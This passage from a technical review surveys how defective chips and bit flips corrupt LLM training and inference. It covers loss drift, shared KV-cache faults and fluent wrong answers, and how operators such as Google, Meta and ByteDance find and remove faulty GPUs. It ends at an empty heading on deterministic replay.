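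In the last comparison, errors accumulated for 2,500 steps while each pair of nodes, one healthy and one defective, trained an eight-billion-weight model with the design of Llama 3 8B. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights moved steadily apart. One defective node matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then quickly diverged.

The weights drifted apart at similar speeds on most of the nodes, even though the nodes' error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors trigger the drift but do not determine its speed. A small error slightly changes the course of the run, and further training widens the difference. The result may be a different model of equal quality, much as if the training data had been shuffled differently.

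Results from fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, mostly support this comparison. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On the commonsense reading test CosmosQA, the model fine-tuned on a healthy node scored 90.8%. Models fine-tuned on 14 of the defective nodes scored between 89.7% and 90.8%, and their answers differed from the healthy node's model on at most 6.2% of questions. Reshuffling the data on healthy hardware changed 6.7% of answers.

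The match was weaker on the science test ScienceQA. Reshuffling the data changed 14.6% of answers, but six defective nodes each changed more, and one changed 21.5%. That node's model was no less accurate than the healthy node's, and a single reshuffled run is limited evidence for comparison. Still, the data do not fully support the claim that faults change a model no more than a new data order does.

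The models fine-tuned on the remaining node did far worse. They scored zero on CosmosQA and on the reading test RACE, although the original model had scored 56% and 74%. On CosmosQA, the loss jumped near the end of training. Other nodes had similar jumps in the middle of training, and their models recovered. A late error can therefore be more damaging than an early one of the same size, because the model has fewer steps left to recover.

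These experiments could overstate or understate the effect on a large run. Every calculation ran on a defective node, whereas a large run would dilute one node's errors among thousands of healthy nodes. On the other hand, the experiments lasted only 2,500 steps, which is short for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The measurements also slowed the accelerators, which seems to have suppressed some errors. One node rarely failed when the researchers checked every module, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step.

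### Unstable training and larger models

Three of the same researchers then studied which training conditions make faults more harmful. They trained a model on 12 defective nodes with different learning rates and counted a node as clearly worse if the final loss on it was more than 0.5% higher than on a healthy node.

| Learning rate | Final loss on healthy node | Worst defective node | Clearly worse nodes |
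|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.675 | 0.17% higher | 0 of 12 |
| 0.001 | 2.635 | 0.32% higher | 0 of 12 |
| 0.005 | 2.613 | Training diverged | 5 of 12 |

The highest learning rate made training less stable even on healthy hardware, and the faults made the instability worse. But that learning rate also gave the lowest loss on the healthy node. Developers who raise the learning rate to get a better model may therefore be choosing the conditions in which a defective chip does the most harm.

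Training was most sensitive to errors in its early phase. When the defective nodes started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, while the learning rate was still at its peak, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above normal. This is consistent with the fine-tuning result, because early errors can send an unstable run off course and late errors leave the model little time to recover.

With stable settings, three models of different widths trained almost normally on all but one of the defective nodes. That node made no errors with the narrowest model and little difference to the next, but the widest model's gradients grew until the calculation produced NaN. Skipping the steps that contained NaN did not stop training from diverging after 1,500 steps.

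One plausible explanation is that a larger model puts a heavier load on the chip. If so, a node that passes a check with a small model could still fail in the real run. The results of the experiments below may also not apply to larger models, since none of them used a model with more than 1.3 billion weights.

### Where simulated faults do most harm

A real defect stays in one place, so researchers have to simulate faults to compare locations. Three studies from 2026 did this in different ways: one by Altenbernd and colleagues, *TrainSDC* by Xia, Xu and colleagues, and *LLM-PRISM*.

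| Study | Models in the main fault tests | Simulated fault |
|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, on one GPU | Flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications |
| Xia and colleagues | SmolLM2 (135 million weights) and NanoChat-GPT (124 million) | Four flipped bits in each of 100,000 values from one component, in 1% of steps |
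| *LLM-PRISM* | GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million weights, on 16 GPUs | Error patterns from a simulation of lasting defects in an NVIDIA H100 |

Altenbernd and colleagues found the backward pass far more sensitive to faults than the forward pass. Faults in the forward pass left the gradient norm at its normal level of about 2, while some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10^19, or to infinity. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Yet in their comparison of individual calculations, every faulty run, including those with a normal loss, ended with different weights from the fault-free run.

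How often the fault occurred also made a large difference. After 1,000 training steps, the 60-million-weight model had a loss of 4.30 without faults and 7.38 with one particular fault in every step. The loss was 4.77 with the fault in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand. Correct steps between faults evidently let the model recover.

A model that recovers from a fault may still lose a lot of training progress. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues introduced a fault lasting one to five steps about once every 100 steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Fault-free runs had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault wasted about 30 to 40 steps. Recomputing suspicious steps brought the loss back to normal. The faults were deliberately severe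 and far more frequent than any company has reported, so these figures are not a forecast for a real run.

Xia and colleagues measured the largest rise in the loss during training separately from the rise that remained at the end, and found that the two had different causes in the forward pass. Faults in the feed-forward module, and in the part of attention that carries content between positions, caused large jumps that later faded. Faults in the part of attention that computes how much weight each position gets caused small jumps but the largest lasting differences.

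Attention uses two lists of numbers for each position in the text, a query and a key. The model compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier one to get a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fault changes the last score to 20, that position gets almost 100%. The model then draws on the wrong part of the text, but the output doesn't look implausible to later layers because it is still a normal-sized value from a real position. During training, the gradients adjust the weights as if that share were correct.

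The pattern held when Xia and colleagues changed the fault rate, the layer and the number of corrupted values. In the backward pass, by contrast, faults in most components caused similarly large deviations. Gradients are typically small, which makes them, like most weights, vulnerable to flips in their exponent bits.

*LLM-PRISM* partly contradicts the other two studies. Across 7,664 training runs, faults in the gradients for the weights did little harm, while faults in the forward pass and in the gradients passed back to earlier layers did more. *LLM-PRISM* attributes this to averaging across GPUs, which dilutes a faulty weight gradient but happens only after the other errors have acted. But the averaging happens within the same training step, so it also dilutes the other errors' effects on the weights. A better explanation may be that the other errors reach the gradients of many layers,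 while an error in one weight gradient stays in one layer. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, where nothing is averaged, which could explain some of the disagreement about the backward pass.

The number format also affected whether a fault was noticeable. In float16, 11.0% of the smaller GPT-2's runs finished with a worse model and 16.7% crashed. In bfloat16 the figures were 6.3% and 26.9%, and in an 8-bit format they were 0.5% and 41.9%. A crash at least alerts the operator, so float16 caused the most damage that an operator could miss, even though it crashed least often.

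### Why the loss curve can look normal

Corruption has little effect on the loss curve, which engineers watch for signs of trouble. Models compute with arrays of numbers called tensors, and Zheng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the tensor values in a training run by either 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On GPUs with real defects, wrong values appeared in the tensors well before the loss changed.

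Normal variation in the loss can hide the effect of corrupted calculations. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A change in the network connections between GPUs can alter that order and shift the loss, even if every chip is healthy. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs, the difference in loss was larger than the change a defective GPU had caused on 64 GPUs.

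Even a visible spike may be hard to interpret. In one production case, ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, but the third and fourth ran normally. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, at different steps from the first two. A software bug would usually cause failures at a consistent point, so the engineers suspected hardware and took the affected nodes offline. If they had stopped after the fourth run, they might have concluded from two normal runs in a row that the problem was gone.

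Corrupted calculations can also make a model less capable while leaving its loss nearly unchanged. *LLM-PRISM* describes a pattern it calls gradual drift, in which the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run while the loss curve looked the same. Models with this pattern scored lower than fault-free models on two language tests, one on filling in missing words from children's books and the other on working out what a pronoun refers to. The models were small and the tests few.

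Xia and colleagues measured how corruption changes a model's individual predictions. They trained two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and corrupted ten values at a time, 813 times over 814 steps. The final loss rose by only about 0.02 in each, but the top-ranked next token differed from the fault-free model's at 5.8% of positions for Llama and 6.9% for Qwen. With protection against the faults, the rate was 0.9% for both. The models had been trained on only about 100 million tokens, so their predictions were probably less settled than those of a finished model.

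### What this means for safety behaviour

A normal loss curve is even weaker evidence that rarely used behaviour is intact. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the training text bears on whether the model refuses a dangerous request, and corruption raises the loss on those tokens by 5, a severe failure. The average loss rises by 0.00005. In Xia and colleagues' tests, repeated fault-free runs of the same small model differed by up to 0.00046, about nine times as much, so an engineer could not see the failure in the curve.

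The calculation shows that such damage could go unnoticed, but it is not evidence that the damage happens. No published study appears to have measured refusals, honesty or any other safety behaviour after training or fine-tuning on faulty hardware. The experiments above measured loss, differences in weights and predictions, and accuracy on ordinary language tasks.

The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning on healthy hardware. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals while improving the model at the new task. It traces this to some of the attention heads involved in refusing, which also carry information related to hallucination. Fine-tuning suppresses these heads, which improves the answers but weakens refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also describes safety behaviour as fragile under fine-tuning.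 Changes to the weights can therefore damage safety behaviour without damaging performance on the task that engineers are monitoring.

Hardware errors may be less harmful than fine-tuning in this respect. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a consistent direction for many steps, while scattered errors mostly do not, unless a fault does something like reverse the sign of a reward. If most faults only lead a run to a different but equally good model, as Ma and colleagues' results suggest, safety training should work about as well on that model as on any other. Developers already accept such differences when they change the order of the data, and they test the finished model anyway.

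That argument is strongest for errors early in pre-training and weaker for errors during safety training, which usually comes late and leaves fewer steps for recovery. Researchers could check it directly by putting the same model through safety training on the paired defective and healthy nodes, then giving both versions the same harmful requests. They would also need several healthy runs with different data orders to learn how much refusal rates vary without any fault. The most informative cases would be the defective nodes whose loss curves looked normal.

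## What faults do to the answers of a model in use

A finished model no longer learns, so a fault during inference cannot spread through weight updates as it can in training. The damage depends mainly on where the wrong value is and how long the computer keeps using it.

### Where a fault can land

A language model first reads the whole prompt in one pass (prefill). It then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding), and each new token joins the input for the next. To avoid repeating work, the program keeps a KV cache, which stores each token's attention key at every layer, along with a second list of numbers, the value, which carries the token's content.

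A wrong number in a stored weight lasts longest, because the GPU uses that weight for every request until someone reloads the model. A wrong intermediate result exists for only one step, but it can affect later ones. It may change the token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on the wrong token. It may also corrupt the keys and values saved in the cache.

A corrupted cache entry normally affects one conversation. But many services begin every request with the same instructions, the system prompt, and keep a single cached copy for all users. A wrong number in that copy reaches every request that reads it until the program discards the copy.

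A corrupted weight also spreads further within one answer than a single calculation error does. A layer multiplies a matrix *X*, which has one row per token, by its weights *W*. For token *t*, the output number in column *j* is

*y*(*t*, *j*) = Σᵢ *x*(*t*, *i*) × *w*(*i*, *j*).

If a weight *w*(*i*, *j*) is wrong, column *j* of the output is wrong for every token. If the chip miscalculates a single output value *y*(*t*, *j*), the error stays in the row for token *t* until attention mixes the tokens, and the rescaling between layers may shrink it before then.

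### Wrong weights and one-off calculation errors

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) compared calculation errors with memory faults, using more than 13 million simulated faults. The main tests used three general-purpose models with seven or eight billion weights. To simulate a calculation error, the researchers flipped one or two bits in a layer's output during one step. To simulate a memory fault, they flipped two bits in a weight, because ECC would correct a single flip, and restored the weight after each answer.

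On average, a fault reduced a model's score by 2.28% of its fault-free level. Corrupted weights did more harm than calculation errors. The largest loss, 13.09%, came from corrupted weights in Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Faults lowered multiple-choice scores by 1.65% on average, and scores on tasks that require written answers by 3.2%. A multiple-choice answer stays correct as long as the model still ranks the right option highest, while a written answer has many tokens that can go wrong. In one GSM8K solution, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step, and the model carried the mistake through the remaining steps to a wrong result.

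Yet written reasoning can also help a model recover from faults. In tests by Sun and colleagues, faults did more damage when the models had to give only the final number than when they worked through the problem first. Calculation errors during the reasoning barely changed the accuracy of the final answers. Corrupted weights still reduced accuracy, because the corruption persisted through both the reasoning and the answer.

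### Timing and location within the model

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) separated the stages of an answer more finely. They flipped single bits in three models of roughly four to nine billion weights each and tested them on 13 tasks. The table gives average accuracy on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and HumanEval (programming problems).

| When the fault occurs | BoolQ, calculation error | BoolQ, wrong weight | HumanEval, calculation error | HumanEval, wrong weight |
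|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Prefill | 82.8% | 82.1% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| First token of the answer | 79.5% | 83.1% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| Later tokens | 83.7% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

On BoolQ the first token is the answer, so faults after that token could not affect the score. In programming, a wrong first token can change the whole solution. The small losses from later faults probably understate the risk, because some of those faults occurred after the model had already finished writing a short program.

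Faults at some later tokens reduce accuracy much more than faults at others. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from step 4 to step 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but dropped by up to 10% at two. They suggest that such steps produce tokens the later reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a calculation, but they did not establish this.

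The effect of a fault also depends on where in the model it occurs. Calculation errors in the last three or four layers reduced accuracy more than errors in earlier layers, probably because little computation remained to dilute them. Chai and colleagues injected faults into individual GPU instructions while six smaller models ran. They found that the most sensitive part was the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output spoiled the answer. The figure was generally below 2% for the normalisation steps and about 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward modules.

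Early layers can also be vulnerable. In Llama 3.2-3B, the first layer had an error rate close to 30%, far above that of the middle and later layers. An operator therefore can't protect only the last few layers of every model and assume that errors in the rest will be corrected.

In mixture-of-experts models, the router is another sensitive part. This small component chooses which few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. When Sun and colleagues corrupted weights in the router, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of tests, and at least one output token changed in 47.4% of those. But the router contains less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random fault rarely hits it. Huang and colleagues found the mixture-of-experts model they tested more resistant to wrong weights overall, because a fault in an expert that the model does not use has no effect.

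### Which bit flips

In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how flipping each of the 16 bits in a bfloat16 number affects a model's answers. In each test, they flipped one bit in the cached values of a system prompt and sent between two and 32 requests to Qwen3-8B. They counted a test as a collapse when every answer changed and shared almost no wording with the original.

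| Flipped bit | Average share of answers that changed | Tests that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest fraction bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 24 of 150 |
| Top exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

In these tests, even the smallest possible error changed a fifth of the answers. The model always picked the token with the highest score, so if two tokens were almost tied, a tiny error could reverse their order and the text would continue from a different word. Many such changes are harmless. For example, in one answer about how to display an atom's name, the example changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen".

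Chai and colleagues found the same peak at the top exponent bit in 32-bit numbers. Flipping one of the lowest 13 bits caused a silent error in less than 1% of runs, while flipping the top exponent bit caused one in up to 24%.

Sun and colleagues compared three floating-point formats and found that float16, with its smaller exponent, was the most resilient and bfloat16 the least. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with weights compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit integers kept nearly 100% of their fault-free score after two bit flips in a weight. An integer format has no exponent, so a flip can only move a weight within its ordinary range.

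### Errors in a shared cache

Like a corrupted weight, a fault in the cached copy of a shared system prompt can affect many requests, but only those that use that prompt. In 120 tests, Yamamoto and Matsuura sent requests with two different system prompts and corrupted the cached copy of one. Answers to requests with the other prompt did not change. An operator who checks the service using a different prompt would therefore see nothing wrong.

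In 240 runs on two models, each with 100 requests after the flip, later requests were about as likely as earlier ones to produce a changed answer. The program never rewrites a completed part of the cache, so the flipped number stays wrong for as long as the copy is in use.

ECC would correct the single bit flips in these tests if they occurred in protected memory, but it would not correct a key or value that a defective circuit had miscalculated before the program saved it.

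A changed answer may still be right, so the number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) therefore measured how often a bit flip turned a correct answer from Qwen3-8B into a wrong one. The table shows the results for the highest fraction bit on the three tasks with checkable answers. Flipping the sign bit gave similar results.

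| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming in Python (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A program can be written differently and still pass its tests, and a chain of reasoning can reach the same option by different steps. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so it rarely changes, but when it does, the fact itself is usually affected. The 59% figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some valid rewordings. It fell to 47% when the researchers read the answers themselves.

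Healthy servers also change some answers, because a server processes several requests together and grouping them differently can alter the rounding. Regrouping alone changed 11% of the programming answers, almost as many as the flip did, and made none of them wrong. On multiple-choice questions, it made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for the flip. The flip therefore did cause harm, but a study that counted changed answers rather than wrong ones would have greatly overstated it.

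Faults mainly harmed answers to questions that were already difficult for the model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question from the model running without faults, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for all 204 of its harmful changes. On the multiple-choice task, they made up half of the tests and accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful changes.

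This pattern may explain why Sun and colleagues found GSM8K the most vulnerable of their tasks, while Chai and colleagues found it relatively robust. Chai and colleagues tested only problems that the model solved consistently when there were no faults, which would have excluded most of the fragile ones.

The number of harmed answers also depends on how long the faulty copy stays in use. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite usage records from a large cloud provider in which cached system prompts remained in use for up to 20 hours. At one request per second, that is 72,000 requests. If the model would otherwise have answered them all correctly, the fault would cause about 220 wrong answers to trivia questions or 2,700 to multiple-choice questions at the measured rates. These figures come from one model and one system prompt, so they are an indication of the problem's scale, not a prediction for another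 service.

### Gibberish and fluent mistakes

Faulty answers range from strings of meaningless symbols to polished text with a wrong conclusion. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, sorted them into four types:

- malformed or endlessly repeated tokens
- text that drifts between languages
- readable text with faulty logic
- answers that stop before the reasoning is complete

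The researchers flipped random bits in the weights of several models, at rates from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand, and tested the models on competition mathematics and programming. At low rates, nearly all the failures were readable answers with faulty logic. In mathematics, language drift and early stops appeared as the rate rose, and eventually most failures were gibberish. In programming, most failures were faulty logic up to a rate of one bit in a billion, and above that rate every failure was gibberish.

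Bit positions offer a likely explanation. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains about 112 billion bits. At one flip per billion bits, about 112 bits flip, and on average seven of those are top exponent bits. At one flip per hundred billion, only about one flips, and there is a 15 in 16 chance that it is not a top exponent bit. According to measurements cited by Wen and colleagues, data-centre memory with ECC has error rates of one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion. Models in a well-run data centre should therefore produce fluent mistakes more often than gibberish.

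The results at the lowest rates need caution because, at one flip per trillion bits, about nine in ten copies of such a model would contain no flipped bits. Most of the faulty logic at that rate was therefore probably the models' ordinary mistakes on hard problems.

Sun and colleagues separately measured how often the two kinds of failure occur. On GSM8K, calculation errors distorted the text of only about 1% of answers, while corrupted weights distorted 13%. Most wrong answers were readable but contained incorrect information, except when the fault was in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers may have overcounted readable mistakes, because they compared answers with the correct solution and could have included mistakes the models would have made without a fault.

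Fluent mistakes matter more than gibberish because people and software are likely to act on them. Gibberish is easy to recognise, and a simple check for repeated tokens can reject it, but a wrong dose or a reversed inequality in a well-written answer is harder to notice. Language models make similar mistakes on healthy hardware, so an engineer who notices one will probably blame the model and leave the faulty chip in service.

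The shared-cache tests support this concern. Every harmful trivia and programming answer kept the format that the prompt required, as did 356 of the 659 harmful multiple-choice answers. A format check would have caught only the other 303. The harmful answers were also to questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without a fault, so neither the format of an answer nor its subject would point to a hardware fault.

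### How resilient large models are

There is some evidence that language models tolerate hardware faults, but in tests by Chai and colleagues this tolerance fell quickly as faults accumulated. A single fault left the output unchanged, token for token, in 78.3% of runs, and most of the other runs crashed. With eight faults per run, only 14.4% of runs produced the correct output.

Averages make models look more uniformly robust than they are. Suppose 50 servers each have one weight fault, and one of those faults ruins every answer while the other 49 have no effect. The average loss is 2%, close to what Sun and colleagues measured, but no single server loses 2%. In the cache tests, for example, 7.3% of flips across all bit positions caused a collapse, but the rate was 85% for the top exponent bit and zero for 12 of the 16 positions.

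An average over fault locations can also hide large differences between them. Huang and colleagues found that cache faults reduced accuracy on a science test by less than one percentage point on average. But when they injected faults into a single layer at a time in one of the models, accuracy was 82.5% for layer 8 and 73.3% for layer 9.

Gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Sun and colleagues found that faults changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by an average of only 0.04%. But calculation errors had considerably improved the scores, so other faults must have made them worse.

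Larger models are not reliably more resistant to faults. Sun and colleagues found no clear link between size and resilience in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Chai and colleagues found that the larger of two related models was less likely to fail after a random fault, but its performance dropped more on several tasks. The useful figure for a safety guarantee is the chance of a serious failure on the requests it covers, which a benchmark average does not provide.

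### What simulated faults leave out

All of these results come from faults that researchers introduced into healthy machines, mostly by flipping one or two random bits. The gate-level simulation in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggests that lasting defects corrupt numbers differently. Of about 600 million wrong outputs, 50.7% had become zero, 48.3% were other ordinary-looking numbers, and 1% were infinite or NaN. Among the numbers with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one, and the exponent bits were the least likely to flip.

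If real defects follow this pattern, random flips exaggerate the share of enormous errors and so probably the share of gibberish. But they also understate how much output some defects corrupt. A fault in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks. None of the inference studies above injected such patterns, so the net effect on a model's answers is unknown. The gate-level study simulated only one simple type of defect and ran short test programs rather than a language model.

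Simulations also differ in how much of the machine they include. A study that alters only weights and layer outputs cannot reproduce an error in a memory address. In the instruction-level tests, such errors caused 11% of the silent failures, for example by writing a correct number to the wrong place. They were also a major cause of crashes, so simpler simulations miss many crashes too.

The most important omission is repeated faults. Sun and colleagues allowed one fault per answer, which is reasonable for particle strikes. *LLM-PRISM* points out that most studies of this kind simulate such transient faults rather than lasting defects. A defective multiplier may fail on many tokens in one answer and again in the next. If it fails only on certain numbers, its errors could recur with some kinds of prompt and never appear with others.

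Sun and colleagues advise hardware designers to focus on protecting memory, because wrong weights did more harm than calculation errors. But the weights stayed wrong for a whole answer, while each calculation error happened only once. The calculating circuits in ByteDance's defective GPUs failed repeatedly. On GPUs like these, calculation errors could do as much harm as wrong weights, and reloading the model would not remove the cause.

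## How faulty chips are found and removed

Operators test chips before and during service, and when a job behaves strangely, they look for a defective chip that may have caused it. They take the defective chips they find out of service. The tests miss many defective chips, and the best method so far for catching the rest is to repeat the work on which the chip failed.

### Tests before a chip enters service

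Manufacturers test chips mainly through scan testing and system-level testing. Scan testing uses extra wiring that links the chip's storage cells into chains. The tester loads a pattern of bits through the chains, lets the logic run briefly and compares the result with the expected bits. System-level testing runs ordinary programs and checks their output. Manufacturers also use burn-in, which runs chips at raised voltage and temperature so that weak ones fail before they ship.

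Manufacturers often regard factory tests of more than several minutes per chip as impractical, while tests in data centres can last hours (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*). At Google, about 5,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that the factory missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, which agrees with Meta's estimate of one device in a thousand.

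Burn-in doesn't remove every weak chip. Google returned some defective chips to their vendors for analysis, and 29% of them failed tests they had passed at the factory. The chips were far from the end of their expected lives, so Mitra and colleagues attribute such early failures to manufacturing defects that worsen in use.

Operators test chips again after installing them in servers. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* describes the routine at one cloud provider. Each new server runs stress tests of its communication and calculating units, then trains a small language model while the provider compares the outputs with correct values computed in advance. The provider repeats the tests when a customer returns the server. It can't test a server that a customer is using, and a large training job may occupy one for months. Some of the defective servers in that study passed the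 initial tests and began to fail only after use in training.

Mitra and colleagues counted where Google found the defective machines of one widely used server type.

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| A few days of tests before the machine did any work | 12% |
| Tests during service, in spare moments or with the machine offline | 29% |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
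| Checks built into important software services | 10% |

The shares cover only defects that Google eventually found, so the first tests probably caught less than 12% of the true total.

### Searching for defects during service

Meta's Fleetscanner program tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Its Ripple program tests machines alongside normal work, running for milliseconds to seconds at a time, and covers the fleet in days. Google scanned idle machines for silent data corruption while it trained the first Gemini models.

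Crashes can also point to a defective chip. Google suspects a CPU core if, within 30 days, it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating system crashes, with at least five crashes across three or more functions. A software bug would usually crash the same function on many cores. Further tests showed that more than 70% of the suspected cores silently corrupted data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

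Meta's Hardware Sentinel looks for faulty chips by analysing software exceptions. Across Meta's fleet, it found 41% more of them than test-based methods did. It works less well for GPUs, which may return a slightly wrong number without ever causing an exception. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to ByteDance's defective GPUs, it caught only 17.5% of them.

Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have developed ways to run scan tests in the data centre, where a test can last longer than in the factory. The test patterns are still based on simplified models of how circuits fail. Defective chips can also remain after a system-level test has stopped finding them. On several occasions at Google, the number of new finds fell, which suggested that few defective chips were left, but further tests then found many more.

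### Why defective chips pass

Many defects affect only certain operations or number formats. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in six formats on four defective GPUs. One GPU gave wrong results only in the ordinary 32-bit format, and another only in the 64-bit format. The other two failed in four of the six formats. All four GPUs gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, so a stress test using only those formats would have passed all four.

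Some GPUs fail only when the values in the matrices are within certain ranges. Whether a defect causes an error may also depend on temperature, voltage and what the chip was doing just before.

Even the right test may have to run for a long time. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already corrupted data, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, which they repeated 920,000 times. One number in the result should have been about −8.6 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large positive number, or infinity.

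Google's measurements show that a few hours of testing may reveal little. Mitra and colleagues checked samples of the training work on AI accelerators known to be defective and found a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours (45 days). If errors occurred at random at this rate, an eight-hour run of the same work would have less than a 1% chance of exposing the defect. A stress test may cause errors more often than ordinary training does, but the rate would have to be hundreds of times higher to detect the defect reliably within a working day.

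Defective GPUs also tend to show normal readings on the measurements that operators usually monitor. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no unusual clock speeds or temperatures. The number of errors that ECC reported was unrelated to the number of wrong calculations, and the performance counters and status registers looked normal. One badly degraded GPU was an exception. It took 50 times as long as normal to do 64-bit multiplications and got all of them wrong. For most defects, however, the only evidence is a wrong result, and an operator needs the correct result to recognise it.

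### Why reported catch rates differ

Three studies from ByteDance give very different figures for what share of defective GPUs the standard tests catch. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's diagnostic program catches 70%. The two later studies found much lower rates.

| Study | Test | Share of defective devices caught |
|---|---|---|
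| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's extended diagnostics | 70% |
| Lei and colleagues | Vendor diagnostics | 25% (2 of 8 machines) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, which multiplies matrices in a loop | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs that expose errors | 37.5% |

The gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance, because a test that caught 70% of defects would catch two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time. A better explanation, from Lei and colleagues, is that their eight machines had all passed strict stress tests before entering service, which had already screened out the defects that were easiest to find.

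Suppose diagnostics catch 70 of 100 defective GPUs on arrival, and the other 30 go into service. Running the same diagnostics on those 30 later will find only defects that the first test missed by chance or that have appeared or worsened since, so the second catch rate can be far below 70%. The GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison were probably a similar selection, because many were found through failures in real training.

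The 70% figure is therefore the better guide to the share of defective GPUs that a first screening removes. For a suspect GPU already in service, the 20% to 37.5% range is more useful for judging what a pass means. If engineers think such a GPU has a 50% chance of being defective, and the test catches 25% of defects with no false alarms, a pass lowers that chance only to 43%.

Diagnostics can also cause problems. They sometimes flag healthy machines, and Wan and colleagues describe a case in which NVIDIA's diagnostic program removed a limit that engineers had set on the GPUs' clock frequency. The GPUs then slowed down, which slowed the training job.

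### From an alarm to a suspect machine

When a training job behaves strangely, engineers must work out whether the cause is the hardware, the software or the data. ByteDance's ByteRobust system checks the easiest explanations first. After an alarm such as a NaN loss or a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient norm, it stops the job and runs the vendor's diagnostics and network tests. For a NaN, every machine also runs one training step of a small reference model on the same input, and the system removes any machine whose output differs by even one bit.

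If the machines pass, ByteRobust restarts the job in case the problem was temporary. If the job fails again, the system restores an earlier version of the training code. If that also fails, it checks for a rare hardware fault using what Wan and colleagues call dual-phase replay, in which groups of machines repeat a shortened version of the job.

For example, a system might group 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, in two different ways. In the first round, they form six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 goes wrong. In the second round, each group contains the machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so the system removes it.

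Meta uses a binary search, running short training jobs on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster. Starting with 1,024 machines, engineers need ten halvings to reach one. A fault that appears in 90% of trials has a 35% chance of appearing in all ten trials, compared with 81% for the two rounds of ByteDance's method. Engineers can repeat a trial that shows nothing, but for a rare fault the repeats soon take longer than the search itself.

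Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, only 1.23% of failures required dual-phase replay, while a simple restart resolved 22.7%. Some of the restarted jobs may still have included a GPU that fails only rarely.

### Deterministic replay step by step

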